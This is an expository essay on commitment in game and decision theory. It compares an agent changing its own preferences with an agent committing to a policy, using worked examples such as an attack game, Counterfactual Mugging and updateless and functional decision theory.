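# Changing One's Own Preferences or Committing to a Policy: Two Routes to Ex Ante Optimality

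## Why an agent can gain by fixing its later choices

In decision theory and game theory, a commitment is anything that fixes an agent's choice in advance. A contract with a penalty clause can do this, and so can a machine, a resolution, or a change in what the agent wants. Commitments are useful because an agent's prospects often depend on what others expect it to do, and it may benefit most if they expect an act that it will have strong reason to avoid when the time comes. The usual example is carrying out a costly threat. A small firm might keep a larger rival out of its market by threatening a price war that would ruin both, but the threat achieves little if the rival can see that the firm would back down.

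An agent that has no contract or machine to bind it can still try to fix its later choices itself. It can change its preferences so that it wants to carry out the threat, or it can choose a policy in advance and follow it without changing its preferences.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better; under uncertainty, the agent compares probability-weighted averages of these numbers. A policy assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every situation the agent might face. Game theorists usually call this a strategy, and Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces it to John von Neumann's 1928 work, in which players choose a plan at the outset for every contingency they could observe. A policy is ex ante optimal if it is the best one judged before the agent learns which situation it will face. An act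 is credible if the other party believes, with good reason, that the agent will do it. Writers on nuclear deterrence had learned by the time of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat has to be credible to work, and that its credibility may depend on how much the threatener would lose by carrying it out.

### The attack game

Suppose A holds something valuable and B must decide whether to attack. If B attacks, A can yield or retaliate. The payoffs are as follows.

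| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B stays out | 10 | 0 |
| B attacks and A yields | 4 | 6 |
| B attacks and A retaliates | 0 | −5 |

We can solve such a game by starting from the last move. Once B has attacked, A yields because yielding gives it 4 rather than 0. B can predict this, so it attacks and gets 6 instead of the 0 it would get by staying out, which leaves A with 4.

Suppose instead that A has a device that retaliates automatically, and B learns of it before choosing. B would get −5 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it stays out. A gets 10 and the device never goes off. A gains 6 because it no longer has the option of not retaliating, which it would have used if B had entered.

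A values retaliation differently before and after an attack, though its utility function stays the same. Before B moves, a known policy of retaliating is worth 10 to A and a policy of yielding is worth 4. After an attack, retaliating is worth 0 and yielding is still worth 4. The policy of retaliating was valuable because it influenced B's choice, and after an attack B has already chosen. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat either before or after the event, but does have an incentive to bind itself to carry it out.

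A gets 10 only if B knows about the policy and believes A will follow it. If B never hears of the device, B attacks and A gets 0, which is worse than having no device.

The order of moves also matters, but a model in which A and B each choose a complete policy at the same time leaves it out. In that model, the attack game has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of policies from which neither side gains by departing alone. In one, B attacks and A yields. In the other, A's policy is to retaliate and B stays out, so A loses nothing by having that policy. Solving the game backward from the last move rules out the second equilibrium, because A would not retaliate if B did attack. Myerson argues that Schelling's examples showed game theorists how much the simultaneous form omits, and that tools for handling timing and information followed, such as Reinhard Selten's work of the 1960s and 1970s.

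Some announcements need no commitment. If retaliating gave A a payoff of 5, A would retaliate out of self-interest, and telling B so would only inform B of the facts. Schelling calls such an announcement a warning. He reserves "threat" for an act that the speaker would clearly prefer not to carry out, and the problem in the attack game arises only with threats.

### Attackers whom no threat deters

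So far every attacker has been well informed and possible to deter. Now suppose a share e of attackers will attack whatever A does. If A has no commitment, everyone attacks, A yields, and A gets 4. If A is bound to retaliate, only that share attacks, so A gets 10 with probability 1 − e and 0 with probability e. A's expected payoff is then 10(1 − e), which is more than 4 only if e is below 0.6.

At e = 0.5, binding itself still gives A a higher expected payoff, 5 rather than 4. But half the time A will retaliate for nothing and get 0, where an unbound agent would get 4. A commitment can be ex ante optimal and still turn out badly quite often, so it matters whether the agent will actually carry it out.

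Schelling analysed a game of the same shape. He writes P for the probability that a threat fails, whether because the threatener misjudged the other side's preferences, the message did not get through, the other side committed itself first, or for any other reason. He scales the threatener's payoffs so that a successful threat is worth 1, making no threat is worth 0, and having to carry the threat out is worth −Y. The threat is then worth making if 1 − P − PY > 0. In the attack game, A gains 6 if the threat succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, so Y is 4/6 and the condition is again P < 0.6.

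He also noticed that the threat need not be certain. Suppose A commits to retaliate with probability π and to yield otherwise. B then expects 6(1 − π) − 5π from attacking, which drops below zero once π passes 6/11, or about 0.55. A threat just above that level deters the same ordinary attackers as certain retaliation does, and against the rest it gives A about 1.8 on average instead of 0. Such a threat beats having no commitment for any e below 11/15, about 0.73. So in this game the best policy in advance is randomised, at least if e does not depend on the size of the threat. Schelling calls that a somewhat special assumption. If attackers differ in how much they fear retaliation, a smaller threat will deter fewer of them.

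The sums also assume that A meets only opponents who leave retaliators alone. Schwarz raises this kind of doubt in the post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. In Newcomb's Problem, a player may take a closed box alone or take it with an open box holding $1,000, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take that box alone. Someone who could bind herself before the prediction to take only the closed box plainly should. But Schwarz describes a second predictor, who fills the closed box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this predictor, so the bound player leaves with $1,000 and the unbound one with $1,001,000. Which disposition pays better overall depends on which predictor one is more likely to meet. A reader commented under the post that people who reward trustworthiness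 are common and people who punish it are rare. That seems right for promises but is much less clear for threats, and the attack game doesn't settle the question, because it takes e and the payoffs as given.

### Schelling's buyer and Strotz's saver

The study of commitment owes most to the American economist Thomas Schelling. Myerson reports that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited him with being the first to point out how much depends on whether an agent can make firm commitments. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. As he put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

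Schelling's best-known illustration is a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He can say that $16,000 is his limit, but this is false and the seller has no reason to believe it. Schelling considers two ways to make it true. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business. The house would then be worth only $16,000 to him, and he could get it at that price, but he would be no better off than if he had paid $20,000 without moving. Or he could make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can see this. He gets the house for $16,000, which is $4,000 less than it is worth to him. Both devices make his limit credible, but moving the business destroys the gain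 it was meant to secure. A change of preferences can fail in the same way.

The economist Robert Strotz studied how a person's plans can conflict with his own later choices. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him down and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The paper considers someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights the utility of consuming at each future date by how far away that date is. As time passes, the dates get closer and their weights change. Strotz finds that the person will generally not stick to the plan that is best today, even if he learns nothing new and nothing unexpected happens.

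Suppose a person counts a pleasure in full if it comes now, at half if it comes in one year, and at 0.4 if it comes in two. In 1956 he must plan for either a treat worth 10 in 1957 or one worth 14 in 1958. The first counts for 5 and the second for 5.6, so he plans to wait. In 1957 the first counts for 10 and the second for 7, so he takes the first. His plan is time-inconsistent because it was best when he made it, but he later prefers to drop it. Strotz proves that a person avoids this problem only if the weight falls at a constant rate, so that a pleasure t years away counts for k^t, with k fixed. The ratio between the weights of any two years then stays the same as those years approach.

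Strotz describes two strategies for a person who foresees this. Precommitment means closing off the later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took his own academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. Consistent planning means giving up on the best plan and choosing the best among those that one will actually follow. An uncommitted A does this in the attack game when it accepts that it will yield. Strotz thinks that precommitment is the better strategy under certainty, and that people use it less than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open.

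Shefrin (2025) classes both procrastination and the dropping of contingency plans as dynamic inconsistency. In Strotz's case, however, the preferences used to judge a plan change over time, and he ends by doubting whether anyone can say which date's preferences ought to rule. In the attack game, A judges plans by the same preferences throughout. "Best in advance" therefore has a clear meaning for A, and one can assess the drawbacks of each kind of commitment without first deciding which date's preferences should count.

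### Outside constraints and the two inner routes

Most of Schelling's devices are outside constraints, which he sorts roughly by how they work. Some remove the option of backing down, as when a driver goes too fast to stop. Others hand the decision to someone with different incentives, such as an insurance company with a reputation to maintain in court. Others attach a penalty to backing down, like the buyer's bet. For this to work in the attack game, A would have to forfeit more than 4 for yielding. With a forfeit of 5, A would get −1 from yielding and 0 from retaliating, so A would retaliate and B would stay out. All these devices depend on something outside the agent, such as a court, a third party who cannot be bought off, or a machine that B can inspect, and often none is available.

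Schelling also describes both inner routes, though he does not compare them. In the 1956 essay, he notes that one can make a threat believable by pretending to want revenge enough to outweigh the damage to oneself, and that this is probably easiest for people who are truly vengeful. An agent that made itself vengeful would be changing its values. Its original values are its earlier utility function, which assigns 10, 4 and 0 to the three outcomes. Its modified values are the ones it acts on afterwards, which rank retaliating above yielding. The other route appears in his example of a negotiator who would really pay twenty, knows that the seller knows it, and is still firmly resolved not to go above sixteen. The negotiator's preferences have not changed, but he has settled on a policy and intends to stick to it. Schelling is not sure what to call this, since the negotiator himself may not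 know what he would do if the tactic failed. Decision theorists now call an agent updateless if it reliably keeps to the policy that looked best in advance, even after it learns facts that make the prescribed act bad for it.

Strotz makes nearly the same distinction in his remarks on upbringing. He supposes, without offering data, that some people are trained so thoroughly in thrift that their tastes change and precommitment never attracts them again, while others learn to behave consistently but keep their old tastes. The second group still precommit when they get the chance, and occasionally lapse into what he calls splurges and binges. This suggests that the two routes can produce the same conduct on most days but different conduct under strain.

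Changing one's preferences and committing to a policy are harder to tell apart in a payoff table. Schelling observed that making a threat amounts to visibly and irreversibly lowering some of one's own payoffs, and that choosing a response in advance, with a penalty for departing from it, has the same mathematical form. If a table gives A −1 for yielding, A might lose money by yielding or might have come to hate giving in. The difference matters when evaluating how well A has done. Economists usually hold preferences fixed for a similar reason. Myerson points out that a theorist who may alter preferences at will can "solve" poverty by teaching the poor to love it. In the same way, any change of values would count as a success if judged by the new values, so a fair comparison has to judge both routes by the original ones.

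The choice between the routes depends on several questions. Is it rational for A to retaliate once B has attacked, if A's values are unchanged and retaliation only hurts? Can every policy be rewritten as a preference, so that both routes lead to the same conduct? B has to be able to tell a real commitment from a pretended one, and a new desire may be easier or harder to verify than a rule of decision. A and B may both later see a way of doing better than the commitment allows, and it matters whether A can still take it. Other people may learn to provoke the commitment, disguise themselves to escape it, or commit themselves before A does. If circumstances change, A may want its old self back, but an agent with modified values may no longer want that. Finally, e was never zero, so retaliation may happen, and A's losses then have to be counted by the values it started with.

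## Changing one's own utility function

An agent that changes its preferences uses its original utility function to choose the change and the new one to act afterwards. Let u be A's original utility function and v one that it might adopt. Let s(v) be the outcome if A adopts v, B learns of this, and each agent then does what is best by its current values. A should choose the v that maximizes u(s(v)), so v matters only through its effect on what A does, and therefore on what B does. In the attack game, u(s(v)) is 4 if A keeps its original values and 10 for any v that makes A retaliate.

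In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, Macintosh (1993) uses much the same idea as a test of rationality. He holds that a set of preferences is rational only if having different preferences would not satisfy that set better. A's original values fail this test. Macintosh gives the example of a man who has no marbles and wants as many of his neighbour's as he can get. The neighbour is tired of guarding them and offers the man five if he comes to want exactly five, since he would then stop trying to steal the rest. The man gets none if he stays greedy, so he should change his preference even when judged by his original desire for as many marbles as possible.

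In a harsher version, the neighbour will hand over five marbles only if the man comes to hate marbles. The man would then have five marbles he doesn't want. Macintosh still defends the change, because the man has to choose by the values he has at the time, and by those values, five marbles are better than none. Scoring by u likewise means that a change of values can count as a success even if the outcome frustrates the agent's new values.

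### A bonus for retaliating or a penalty for yielding

A can make itself retaliate by adding a bonus w to the value of retaliating, as a vengeful person might. Retaliating is then worth w and yielding is still worth 4, so A retaliates if w is above 4. Or A can subtract a penalty p from the value of yielding, as someone who hates giving in might. This works if p is above 4, the same threshold as for a money forfeit for yielding. Here are A's values in four cases.

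| What happens | Original values | Bonus of 7 | Bonus of 12 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B stays out | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B attacks and A yields | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| B attacks and A retaliates | 0 | 7 | 12 | 0 |

In all three modified cases, B stays out and A gets 10 by its original values. But with a bonus of 12, A would prefer being attacked to being left in peace. This does no harm in the game as it stands, because A has no move before B's. If A did have an earlier move, such as a chance to insult B or hide its strength, it would use it to provoke a fight that is worth 0 by its original values. A penalty of any size can't have this effect, because peace is still worth 10 to A and an attack is never worth more than 0.

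A bonus can distort A's earlier choices even when it is below 10. Suppose A learns that one of the attackers whom no threat deters is on the way, and that it could block the attack at a cost of 5. By the original values it should pay, since it would keep 5 instead of retaliating and getting 0. With the penalty A does pay. With a bonus of 7 it doesn't, because it values the coming fight at 7 and a peace bought for 5 at only 5. In general, the bonus lowers the most that A would spend on preventing an attack from 10 to 10 − w. So if A has to use a bonus, it should use the smallest one that works. (The two forms also differ in how much B would have to offer after an attack to buy A off, which matters for renegotiation.)

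Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, gives another reason to prefer penalties to bonuses. He models a commitment as a change in the agent's utility function that lowers the value of breaking the commitment without changing the value of keeping it. If keeping a commitment earned a bonus, he points out, we would have reason to promise things we were going to do anyway, like eating breakfast.

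Pruss then imagines an agent that can lower its utility function wherever it likes but can never raise it. Such an agent would lower the value of giving in to blackmailers who are good at predicting its behaviour, and they would then leave it alone. It also could not easily reverse this. If A has a penalty of 5 and has been attacked, it can get itself to yield only by lowering the value of retaliating below −1, and it would then end up with −1 instead of 0. Pruss adds that the agent would benefit from raising the value of giving in, if it could. That is true if the agent wants a high score by whichever utility function it ends up with. But if A judges every change by the values it has at the time, it has no reason to raise the value of yielding either, because by those values yielding is worth −1 however it comes about.

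The penalty can be a promised loss instead of a feeling. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) presents a formal model in which players can publicly promise before play to give away or destroy some of their own utility in outcomes they specify, up to a limit δ. They can repeat this in further rounds for as long as all of them vote to continue. If δ is above 4, A could promise to destroy more than 4 of its own utility if B attacks and A yields. This removes the equilibrium in which B attacks and A yields, even when they choose their policies at the same time. Like the forfeit in Schelling's bet, what A destroys is a loss by its original values too, whereas a mere dislike of yielding is not. The difference matters only if A does yield, by mistake or because something has changed.

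A weaker change is to stop caring about some differences between payoffs. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) studies players who sort payoffs into categories such as "unacceptable" and "fair" and treat everything within a category as equally good. If A put both 4 and 0 under "unacceptable", it would have no reason to yield after an attack, but no reason to retaliate either. Unlike the bonus and the penalty, this change leaves A with a tie, so whether B stays out depends on how B expects A to break it.

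All these changes apply to every attacker alike. Macintosh suggests a more selective preference, to retaliate only against those whom the preference would deter. A would then yield to the share e of attackers who attack whatever it does, and get 4. Everyone else would stay out, leaving A with 10, so its average would be 10 − 6e. At e = 0.5 this comes to 7, against 5 for an A that always retaliates and 4 for one that never does. But A would need some way to recognise undeterrable attackers other than by their having attacked. Anyone who attacks knowing of A's preference looks like someone it failed to deter, and if A excuses them all on that ground, it will never retaliate.

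### Choosing a conscience

Changing one's values can help with trust as well as threats. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) asks whether a self-interested person would want to have a conscience. He begins with blushing, which may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. In his model, people's tastes are not fixed at the start but emerge according to how well they help with market failures in which people need to bind themselves to acts that will later seem unattractive. The resulting tastes are very different from those economists usually assume.

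A small game shows how having a conscience could benefit a player. *Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) uses the same game for a related purpose. One player, the truster, can opt out, which leaves both with 0, or can trust the other player, the trustee. The trustee can then cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or defect, which gives the trustee 2 and the truster −1. An ordinary trustee defects. The truster foresees this and opts out, so both get 0.

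If the trustee acquires a conscience that lowers the value of defecting by more than 1, the trustee will cooperate, so the truster can safely trust and both get 1. By the trustee's original values, which still rank defecting highest, the conscience raises the trustee's payoff from 0 to 1. It is the same kind of penalty as A's penalty on yielding, but it backs a promise.

A conscience can also be too weak to help. Rauh and Seccia (2014), in *Honesty and Adverse Selection*, model honesty as a disutility from deceiving someone, and note that an honest person in this sense may still deceive. In the trust game, a trustee whose conscience lowers the payoff from defecting by only 0.5 still gets 1.5 from it, and so defects. Rauh and Seccia also discuss Frank's point that a seller's honesty cannot affect trade unless the seller can signal it credibly. Frank looked for such signals in involuntary physical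 signs. Blushing is a good example because it is hard to fake or suppress.

The truster could change instead. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's later book as treating guilt as a restraint on cheating and anger as a motive to punish cheats, however much the punisher loses by it. Friedman and Singh model the anger by letting the truster respond to a defection by doing harm h to the trustee, which lowers the truster's own material payoff by c for each unit of harm. The truster also has a taste for revenge of strength v, which adds v ln h to its utility after a defection but nothing to its material payoff. It therefore picks h to maximise v ln h − ch, which gives h = v/c, and the revenge lowers its material payoff by v. A trustee who expects this gets 2 − v/c from defecting and 1 from cooperating, so it cooperates if v is greater than c.

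Suppose c is 0.5. A truster with v = 0.6 would do 1.2 of harm after a defection, leaving the trustee with 0.8, which is enough to secure cooperation. The truster would still much prefer not to be betrayed, since betrayal would leave it with about −1.5 even counting the pleasure of revenge. With v = 3, however, it would get about 1.4 from betrayal followed by revenge, more than the 1 it gets from cooperation, even though its material payoff would be −4. As in the attack game, too large a bonus makes the agent prefer to be injured. Friedman and Singh observe that many earlier models of vengeance tended to unravel because slightly less vengeful people did slightly better materially.

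### Two firms and a taste for sales

In these games, a change of values has to reach some threshold before it has any effect. In a market where firms can adjust their output by small amounts, even a slight change can raise a firm's profit. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 − q1 − q2, where q1 and q2 are the amounts they sell. Firm 1's profit, q1(12 − q1 − q2), is highest at q1 = (12 − q2)/2, and firm 2's is highest at q2 = (12 − q1)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm sells 4 units. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

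Now suppose firm 1 acts as though each unit it sells were worth 3 more than the price, and firm 2 knows this. Firm 1 chooses q1 = (15 − q2)/2, while firm 2's rule is the same as before. The firms therefore produce q1 = 6 and q2 = 3, and the price is 3. Valuing sales as well as profit raises firm 1's profit to 18, while firm 2 earns 9.

Firm 1's gain comes from firm 2's response. If firm 2 kept its output at 4 when firm 1 sold 6 units, the price would be 2 and firm 1 would earn 12, which is 4 less than before. But firm 2 cuts its output to 3, which raises the price by 1 on each of firm 1's 6 units. This adds 6 to firm 1's profit, more than making up for the loss of 4.

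If firm 2 never learned of the change, it would go on selling 4. Firm 1 would sell 5.5, and its hidden taste for sales would reduce its profit from 16 to 13.75.

The size of the bonus also matters. If firm 1 adds t to the value of each unit, it sells 4 + 2t/3, firm 2 sells 4 − t/3, and firm 1's profit is 16 + 4t/3 − 2t²/9. This profit is highest at t = 3. At t = 6 it falls back to 16, which is what firm 1 would earn with its original values, and for larger t it is below 16.

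Even a very small bonus raises firm 1's profit. At t = 0.3, firm 1 sells 4.2 units and firm 2 sells 3.9. Firm 1 loses 0.04 by overselling but gains 0.42 because firm 2 sells less. When the bonus falls from 3 to 0.3, the loss shrinks a hundredfold while the gain shrinks only about fourteenfold. Profit is nearly flat around a firm's best output, so the firm loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from it. But even a small cut in its rival's output raises the price on everything the firm sells.

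### Why some distortion nearly always pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that this reasoning extends far beyond one market. In their model, each player maximises its true payoff plus a distortion whose strength, t, can be positive, negative or zero. Positive and negative t might represent altruism and spite, or overconfidence and underconfidence. A distortion is "unilaterally beneficial" if some nonzero t gives the player a higher true payoff than t = 0 does, while the other player has no distortion. This is the scoring rule from the start of the section, but with a choice of t instead of a free choice among all utility functions.

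Their argument looks at what happens to player 1's true payoff π1 when t moves slightly away from zero. Write x1 and x2 for the two players' equilibrium actions. The payoff changes at the rate

(∂π1/∂x1)(dx1/dt) + (∂π1/∂x2)(dx2/dt).

The left-hand term is the effect of player 1's own change of behaviour. It is zero because an undistorted player already maximizes its payoff given player 2's action, so ∂π1/∂x1 = 0 there. The remaining term is the effect of player 2's response. In the market above, an extra unit from firm 2 reduces firm 1's profit by 4, and firm 2 cuts its output by a third of a unit for each unit of bonus, so firm 1's profit rises at a rate of 4/3 per unit of bonus. Whenever the remaining term is not zero, a small distortion in the right direction raises player 1's true payoff.

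Heifetz and colleagues prove that it is not zero for almost every combination of game and type of distortion. A slight random change to the payoffs would almost certainly remove any exception. One exception is a game between two firms selling unrelated products, since neither firm's profit depends on what the other does. Another is a distortion that doubles all of a player's payoffs, because it doesn't change anyone's behaviour.

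The "almost every game" result applies only to games with a continuous range of actions and smooth payoffs, where the equilibrium is in pure strategies and does not sit at the edge of what players can do. It also shows only that some amount of a given distortion helps, in one direction or the other. If a little altruism helps a player, a little spite will normally hurt it. A distortion that helps in a small amount may not help in a large one, as with firm 1 at t = 7.

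Their main results also assume that each player sees the other's preferences perfectly. They analyze one market in which distortions survive some noise in what players see, and they cite models in which undistorted preferences prevail when players can't see each other's preferences at all.

The theorem doesn't cover the attack game, because A can only yield or retaliate. A still yields and B still attacks unless the bonus for retaliating exceeds 4, so a bonus of 1 has no effect. Heifetz and colleagues say that their method is unsuited to pure-strategy equilibria in games with finitely many actions, though similar results hold in some of these games. The attack game therefore needs its own calculation, while the theorem adds evidence that the effect is common in other games.

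The theorem does not require anyone to change their own preferences. Heifetz and colleagues are mainly interested in evolution. They show that if types with higher true payoffs become more common over time, the population never settles on pure payoff maximisers. They also apply the result to delegation, where a player hires someone with different preferences to play on its behalf. In almost every game of this kind, some such delegate would do better for the player than one who shared its preferences. Firm 1's owner could keep her own values and hire a manager who loves sales. The calculations are the same as if she had changed her own preferences, but she would still judge the results by profit and could perhaps replace the manager.

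This assumes that only one side changes. If both firms can give themselves a publicly known bonus, each has reason to, and in equilibrium each chooses 2.4. Each firm then sells 4.8 and earns 11.52, compared with 16 if neither had changed. But a firm that went back to caring only about profit while its rival kept the bonus would earn 10.24. Heifetz and colleagues report a matching result for a population of such firms. With noisy observation and some limits on the starting mix of types, the bonus settles at b²α/(4 + 2b − b²), where b measures how strongly one firm's sales lower the other's price and α is the price when nobody sells anything. They keep b below 1, but as b approaches 1 with α at 12, the bonus also approaches 2.4.

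## Choosing a policy and keeping one's values

An agent can also keep its utility function and change how it chooses. On most accounts of rational choice, an agent learns which situation it is in, updates its beliefs, and then takes the act with the highest expected utility. An agent that chooses by policy instead calculates the expected utility of each available policy, using the beliefs it held before learning its situation. It picks the best policy and does what that policy prescribes for the situation it is in.

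In symbols, let π be a policy and π(s) the act it assigns to situation s. Let u be the agent's original utility function and P its prior beliefs, meaning those it held before it learned its situation. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ P(x | π) u(x),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. The agent finds the policy π* with the highest V and, in situation s, does π*(s). An agent that chooses act by act instead takes the act a that maximises Σ P(x | s, a) u(x). Both agents use the same u, but only the second lets its beliefs about s into the calculation.

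The two methods usually agree. They agree when the policy has no influence on which situations arise and the outcome in each situation depends only on what the agent does there. V then splits into a separate sum for each situation, so the best policy is to take the best act in each. The methods can disagree when either condition fails. In the attack game, the first condition fails because A's policy affects whether B attacks.

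*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that choosing a policy does better than choosing act by act wherever the two methods differ. An agent that chooses among policies can always pick the policy of taking the best act in each situation, but an agent that chooses act by act cannot imitate every policy. "Better" here means better on average by the agent's prior beliefs, so the argument isn't decisive for someone who doubts that those beliefs should still count after the agent has learned more.

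### Retaliating without wanting to

Suppose one attacker in ten will attack A no matter what A does. A moves only after an attack, so its policy only has to cover that situation.

| A's policy after an attack | Against deterrable attackers | Against the rest | Average in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always retaliate | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Retaliate with probability just over 6/11 | 10 | about 1.8 | about 9.2 |

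If we set aside the randomised policy and B attacks, A can infer that B is one of the undeterrable tenth, and that it will get 0 by retaliating and 4 by yielding. If A chose act by act, it would yield. But if A chooses by policy, it retaliates, because it still compares 9 for a policy of retaliating with 4 for a policy of yielding, without taking the attack into account. A does this even though it would prefer the 4, has no desire for revenge or aversion to yielding, and expects no later benefit.

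An A that has given itself a penalty of 5 for yielding also retaliates, but it does so because it now values yielding at −1. If an unforeseeable power cut stops A from retaliating, the A with the penalty counts this as a loss, while the A that was only following a policy is 4 better off by the only values it has. The A that follows a policy also never comes to value a fight, so it avoids the trouble that a bonus for retaliating can cause.

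The randomised policy also requires A to draw lots after an attack and abide by the result. If A drew a second time whenever the first draw came out for retaliation, its chance of retaliating would fall from about 0.55 to about 0.3, and B would attack if it knew this.

An agent that chooses by policy will sometimes yield. If B will attack whatever A's policy is, perhaps because B cannot learn the policy, then retaliating is worth 0 and yielding is worth 4, so A yields. The best policy depends on P(x | π), and in particular on how closely B's behaviour follows A's policy.

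### Paying after a lost coin toss

Nesov (2009) devised a case without a threat in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that is very good at predicting choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first learns of this arrangement when Omega appears, reports that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money. Nesov stipulates that the offer will never recur and that paying has no other consequences.

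An agent that chooses act by act compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing had an expected value of $0. An agent that chooses by policy therefore pays. What the agent gets on heads depends on what it would do on tails, even though its policy doesn't affect how the coin lands.

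Paying is the better policy even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. If Omega is right with probability q, the expected value in advance is 5,000q − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − q) for refusing, so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

The mugging is a harder case for policy choice than the attack game. A loses nothing by making a threat that deters everyone, whereas an agent with the policy of paying loses $100 half the time, even if Omega never makes a mistake. Other kinds of commitment also come too late. As Nesov points out, a forewarned agent could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay, but this agent learns of the deal only after the toss. By then it has no reason to change its values either, since by its original values a new desire to pay would only cost it $100.

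As in Newcomb's Problem, the result depends on which predictors the agent expected to meet. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival being who gives $10,000 to exactly the people who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance of meeting the rival rather than Omega, the expected value in advance is $4,950(1 − p) for paying Omega and $10,000p for refusing, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. When Omega asks for the money, the agent knows it has not met the rival, but the calculation still includes the rival at its prior probability.

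Another reader asked why an agent should use its old beliefs when it has better ones. If P already includes the fact that the coin landed tails, then V itself favours keeping the money. So the definition is incomplete until someone says which moment's beliefs to use. In the attack game the natural choice is the moment before A learns whom it faces, but other cases are less clear. (One variant, open-minded updatelessness, lets an agent revise its policy when it learns of possibilities it had never considered.)

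### Updateless, functional and resolute agents

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described what became updateless decision theory. Dai's agent is an algorithm that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. It treats the world as a program that runs this algorithm, and works out what would happen in the program for each possible output. If the agent is unsure which program describes the world, it weighs several. After receiving its input, it still considers the parts of a program in which it would have seen something else.

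Dai writes the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always ends up with $100. The difference is again $4,950.

This version of the theory scores one output for one input at a time. Dai later replaced it with a version that scores whole mappings from inputs to outputs, or policies, and only this later version maximises V. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both formally. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with an agent that sees a coin land and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. If the agent scores only its answer for heads, it has to guess its answer for tails. If it thinks it has less than a one-in-three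 chance of choosing $20 on tails, $10 will look better on heads. An agent that scores whole policies chooses $20 either way, because that policy gives $20, while choosing $10 either way gives $10 and mixing gives nothing.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) focuses on how a choice is connected to other people's predictions of it. The agent it describes treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best results. A good predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so the agent and the model compute the same function, much as two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. The agent therefore assumes the prediction will match whatever it decides.

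In one of their examples, an agent and her psychological twin each decide, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. An agent who takes her twin's choice as given defects, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. A functional agent reasons that she and her twin will reach the same conclusion, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz rejects this way of judging agents' rationality by how well they fare.

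This idea helps to fill in P(x | π) by connecting a policy to other people's predictions. It doesn't settle whether to count outcomes that the agent's observations have already ruled out. In the mugging, an agent that considers only worlds where the coin landed tails will keep its $100, even if it accepts that Omega's prediction matches its choice. Updateless agents still count the heads worlds. According to LessWrong, Dai also prefers to treat a choice as evidence about the rest of the world, whereas functional decision theory relies on something closer to a diagram of causes. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nobody had found a fully satisfactory formal account of these logical connections.

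Resolute choice comes from a different tradition and doesn't require a predictor. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988) responds to David Gauthier's constrained maximization, the view that a disposition to cooperate can be rational even where defecting would be better for the agent. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) describes McClennen's resolute agent as one that decides at the outset which plan it prefers and then carries it out.

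Thoma's example is a person on a coffee break who would most like to watch one episode of a TV show, would next prefer none, and least wants to watch two. After one episode, however, she will for a while prefer two to one, and one to none. If she expects to give in, she won't start at all. A resolute person watches one episode and stops. At every point she prefers one episode to none, so no earlier or later stage of her loses by the resolve. On Thoma's account, gains of this kind are McClennen's justification for being resolute. (Thoma herself argues that the defence fails as long as an agent's preferences over outcomes are the standard of instrumental rationality.)

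This justification only partly applies to the attack game. If the threat works, A is better off at every stage. But if B attacks anyway, A gets 0 by retaliating, instead of the 4 it would have had without the resolve to retaliate. So A doesn't benefit if it has to retaliate, and neither does the agent whom Omega asks for $100. Updateless decision theory covers these cases because it averages over them and doesn't require every stage of the agent to benefit.

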